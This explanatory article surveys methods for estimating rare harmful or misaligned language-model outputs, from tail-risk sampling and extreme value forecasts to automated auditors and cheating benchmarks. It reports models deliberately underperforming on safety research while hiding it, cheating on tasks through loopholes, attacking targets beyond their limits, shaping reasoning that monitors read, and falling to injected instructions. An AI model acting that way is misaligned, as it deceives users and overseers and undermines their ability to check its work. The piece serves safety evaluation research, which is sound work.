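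Whether a chatbot gives a harmful answer depends on the user's prompt and on the model's partly random choice of words. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five small open models. When each model gave only its most likely answer, between 0.3% and 16.6% of the questions got a harmful one. When each model gave 10,000 random answers per question, between 17.9% and 99.5% of the questions got at least one harmful answer. Two models that tied at 1.6% in the first test reached 63.9% and 74.0% in the second.

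Another model judged the answers, and with so many answers to each question, even a very low error rate could distort the results. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of the questions would seem to have produced a harmful answer even if none had.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A test without failures is more informative if the tester can measure how close each prompt came to causing one. Two prompts may both get a safe answer, although one would cause a failure once in 100 attempts and the other once in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, p. They use the highest values in a small random sample to forecast the highest values in a much larger one:

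1. Draw a random sample of prompts and estimate p for each.
2. Turn each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = a·ψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts with a score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to find the score that only one prompt in n exceeds.

Since that share is 1/n, the last step gives

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a,

and the forecast probability is p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))). The slope a is negative because fewer prompts have higher scores.

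The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. According to the theory, the highest values of many random quantities follow one of three patterns. The tail of one of these, the Gumbel distribution, becomes a straight line on this scale. Jones and colleagues have only a loose argument for expecting the Gumbel pattern here, so their experiments are the main evidence for the method.

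If the line holds, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies ln p(n) by the same factor. Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 has a p of one in a million and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. The power of ten has gone from −6 to −4, so the factor is two thirds:

| Number of prompts | Highest p among them | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
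| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 million | 6.5% | Forecast |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see no failures. But according to the forecast, a million prompts would probably include one that produces a failure about once in 15 attempts.

The chance of at least one failure can be high even if no single prompt is likely to cause one. If a system answers 10,000 prompts once each, and each answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

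### How far off the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents and had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each. They used the probabilities that four Anthropic models assigned to each word to measure how likely the models were to give one particular harmful answer. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the results for sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and compared the forecasts with the actual results.

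In a second experiment, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different sets of background instructions, such as orders to act as a health assistant. They measured how often it chose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. The rival method in the table fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The figures are the typical factors by which forecasts were wrong, converted from the reported errors:

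| Forecast | Line through the highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful answer | 47 | 235 |
| Share of prompts above a danger threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 19 | 330 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Share of instructions that lead to a misaligned choice | 11 | 12,600 |

With a forecast that is wrong by a factor of 47, a developer can't know whether to expect ten failures or 400, but can still distinguish a risk of one in 1,000 from one in a billion. Larger samples reduced the typical error in the first row from a factor of about 105 with 100 prompts to about 22 with 1,000. Forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous mistake in a safety test, and the line produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

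Counting only one exact answer misses other wordings of the same information. In a smaller trial with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers therefore sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt and counted any that contained a key term. Their forecasts of the highest probability were then typically off by a factor of only 1.5. But sampling 100 answers for each of 1,000 prompts takes 100,000 answers, enough to try 100,000 prompts once each. The method saves much more work when the tester can read the probabilities directly.

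Forecasts can also help a tester decide how much to pay for test prompts. Jones and colleagues compared two models that write prompts, one of which cost 10 to 100 times as much per prompt as the other. Using forecasts to choose between them on a fixed budget gave the better choice in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was better more often. When the two choices differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

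The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts the model will receive in use. Jones and colleagues did not test cases where this is false, such as when attackers change their prompts after seeing the model's replies. They generated their prompts with a model instructed to seek harmful information, so the forecasts apply to people who write similar prompts. The ten highest values also vary by chance from one sample to the next, and a small sample may not reach the part of the distribution where the line is straight.

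A defect class with no near misses would be even harder. Suppose a chatbot fails whenever a prompt contains an odd phrase that appears once in ten million prompts. A sample of 1,000 has a 0.01% chance of including the phrase, and the scores of the other prompts may not reveal the defect. Most of the comparisons stopped at 90,000 prompts. Jones and colleagues think the line would extend to billions, but nobody has checked it that far.

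### Rare words from very small models

A few months earlier, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center had studied a simpler version of the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often a model would produce one particular word, or part of a word, when given random text. Their models had one, two or four layers and were small enough to run on 4.3 billion random inputs for each of eight kinds of text. This gave them nearly exact answers for words that appeared between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion.

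Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times. Random sampling with this budget has a 48% chance of seeing the most common of these words even once, and a 0.007% chance for the rarest. Wu and Hilton compared four alternatives:

- One method works out which input words tend to favour the target word, draws those more often, and weights the results as DeepEST does.
- A second also uses weights, but changes an input one word at a time, so it can find combinations of words that matter together.
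- A third splits the model's internal activity on each input into two parts and recombines the parts from different inputs. If the parts are independent, 65,536 runs provide 4.3 billion artificial ones.
- The last assumes that the target word's score follows a bell curve, and reads the probability off the tail.

The two weighted methods did best, followed by recombination. The bell curve was barely better than guessing the same probability for every word, the baseline Wu and Hilton used to represent random sampling. The first weighted method did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of words.

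Wu and Hilton were nevertheless more interested in recombination, because the weighted methods have to find an input that causes the failure. Some programs scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can work out which input leads to a given output, even though it is easy to calculate how often each output occurs. An estimate that doesn't depend on finding a failing input could cover defects that both random and designed tests miss.

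Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the same models and found problems with Wu and Hilton's comparison, which had adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities that a real tester wouldn't have. Without the adjustment, the weighted methods often estimated the rarest probabilities as zero, while recombination tended to overestimate them.

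Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If a failure requires passing eight stages, and a tenth of the cases that reach each stage get past it, the failure has a probability of 0.1^8, or one in 100 million. A tester can estimate each stage's pass rate from a modest sample. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, this method was more accurate than recombination on two of the three models and about as accurate on the third. Recombination scored better under the original rule because it tended to overestimate, and that rule gives a penalty of 6.7 points for an estimate ten times too low but only 1.4 for one ten times too high.

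### Making a failure common and working back

Later methods estimate the probability of harmful behaviour in whole answers from much larger models. Angell and colleagues sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 ordinary answers would have only a 5% chance of containing any failure. They also found that harmless-looking changes to a question's wording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one question can be far off for its paraphrases.

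Reichherzer and colleagues start from a failure that developers have already trained a model to avoid. In one example, the model must write a program that compares two secret codes without revealing anything through its running time, and it fails if it writes an ordinary comparison. The researchers reversed the effect of the training step by step until 124 of 1,024 answers failed. They used the word probabilities in those failures to work out how quickly the failure rate changes with each step, which gave them a trend they could follow back to the trained model.

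In this example, the trained model was 5.5 steps away. If the failure rate fell fivefold with each step, the estimate would be 12.1% / 5^5.5, or about one in 58,000. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The method could estimate rates as low as one in 100,000 from about 1,000 labelled answers, while random testing can need hundreds of thousands.

Uesato and colleagues used a similar idea when they predicted a robot's later falls from its early ones, and this method has a similar weakness, because the altered model may fail in different ways from the real one. Reichherzer and colleagues found this with longer code, where weighting sometimes gave badly wrong estimates and the trend did better. The tester also needs both versions of the model and all their word probabilities, which few outsiders have for commercial chatbots. Liu, Didier and colleagues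 (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid altering the model by stopping its answers partway and spending more of the budget on those that seem likely to end in failure.

Some rare failures also form clear defect classes. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on school mathematics problems in which the numbers varied. On one problem about coloured balls, about 82% of one model's failures occurred on inputs containing one particular fraction. A sampler that learned to favour such inputs could measure error rates of 0.01% to 0.1% with a standard error of about 1% of the rate. For a model that failed on 0.0254% of problems, random testing would need about 39 million answers to match that precision.

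### Scenarios written by automated auditors

All these methods need a clear definition of the failure and a way to sample situations where it might occur. That is difficult for an agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks, because a failure may depend on what happened an hour earlier. Automated auditors, some of which researchers call investigator agents, use a language model to invent the situations. With Petri, a tool from Anthropic, a researcher describes what to look for, and an auditor model simulates the user and the software tools in a long exchange with the model under test. Another model then scores the transcript. Anthropic's Bloom takes a description of one behaviour, writes many scenarios meant to trigger it, and measures how often it appears.

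Anthropic tested OpenAI's public models with designed scenarios in 2025, and argued that such scenarios are likely to catch behaviour that ordinary testing with real users would miss. It also noted that designing each scenario involves more choices than any single team can explore in full. The failure rate an auditor reports therefore applies only to that auditor's scenarios. To find out how much the auditor adds to random testing, a researcher could run the model on the same number of tasks chosen at random from real use and have the same judge score the results.

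Tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra suggest that random testing and designed tests can rank the same models' safety differently. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra drew about half as many serious flags for misaligned behaviour as the older GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use. The UK's AI Security Institute designed simulated cybersecurity tasks to see whether the models would attack targets outside their given limits. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%.

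Both results can be right, because few everyday tasks offer an opportunity to attack anyone. The oracle in the first test may also have missed some of Astra's failures if its flags depended on the written reasoning that monitors can read, since Astra is much better than Sol at controlling that reasoning.

Real use can reveal behaviour that no auditor was looking for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff trying out a model built for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures before restoring it. The staff's everyday tasks served as random tests, though the staff were probably not typical users.

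### The same task under two descriptions

Astra also had a defect that no single answer would reveal. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers noticed that it seemed to do poor work on safety research, for example by giving up on solutions that worked. To check this, the company built pairs of coding tasks, one described as safety research and the other as research to make models more capable. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, the code in each pair did the same thing, and only the names, comments and documentation differed. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other, according to the result quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

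The failure is the difference between the two scores. A tester who saw only the safety tasks would have had no reason to suspect it, because a score of 10% could mean that the tasks were hard. CheckList's invariance tests also compare two versions of an input, but they count a single changed answer as a failure.

A random sample of real work would include both kinds of research, but probably not equally difficult examples of each. If the safety tasks happened to be harder, a gap of six points would appear even in a model that treated both kinds alike, and if they were easier, a real gap could be hidden.

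Pairs also reduce the number of tasks needed. Suppose the share of items a model completes varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, but the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of only five points. To measure the gap with a standard error of two points, a tester needs about 113 unrelated tasks of each kind, but only seven pairs. If only 2% of the work in a random sample were safety research, the tester would have to go through about 5,600 tasks to find 113 of that kind.

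The company's records of everyday use contained a much weaker signal. IT之家 reports that Astra's written reasoning showed an explicit decision to help less without telling the user in 0.25% of safety tasks and 0.11% of capabilities tasks. Random samples of 1,000 tasks of each kind would contain, on average, 2.5 and 1.1 such cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But someone had to suspect that the description mattered before building the pairs, and that suspicion came from ordinary work.

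### Twenty-five scenarios for cheating

Designed scenarios can also produce very different rates for what seems to be the same behaviour. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of how AI agents behave. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often an agent cheats, by exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the results over 25 scenarios, while IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* covers CheatBench, a separate benchmark from the Center for AI Safety:

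| Model | Gray Swan | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | – |

Claude Opus 5.5 cheated nearly three times as often on CheatBench. IT Brew also reports 78% for Grok and 75% for Gemini but doesn't specify the versions. The rate depends on which scenarios the testers choose, as with the robot arms.

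With 25 scenarios, a low average can depend on one of them. A model that cheats in 20% of runs of one scenario and never in the others scores 0.8%. If the testers replaced that scenario, the score could fall to zero, and if they replaced four of the others with scenarios like it, the score would rise to 4%. Large gaps, such as the one between 0.8% and 62.8%, are much less likely to come from the choice of scenarios.

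The measured failure rate also depends on the number of attempts. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists an attack success rate of 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon on a benchmark where outsiders hide malicious instructions in material that the agent reads. According to iAfrica, this is the share of cases in which at least one of up to 15 attacks worked. If the attacks were independent and equally strong, each would succeed about 0.16% of the time.

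A single sentence in a scenario can change the result. Mantas Mazeika, a CheatBench author, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit cheating.
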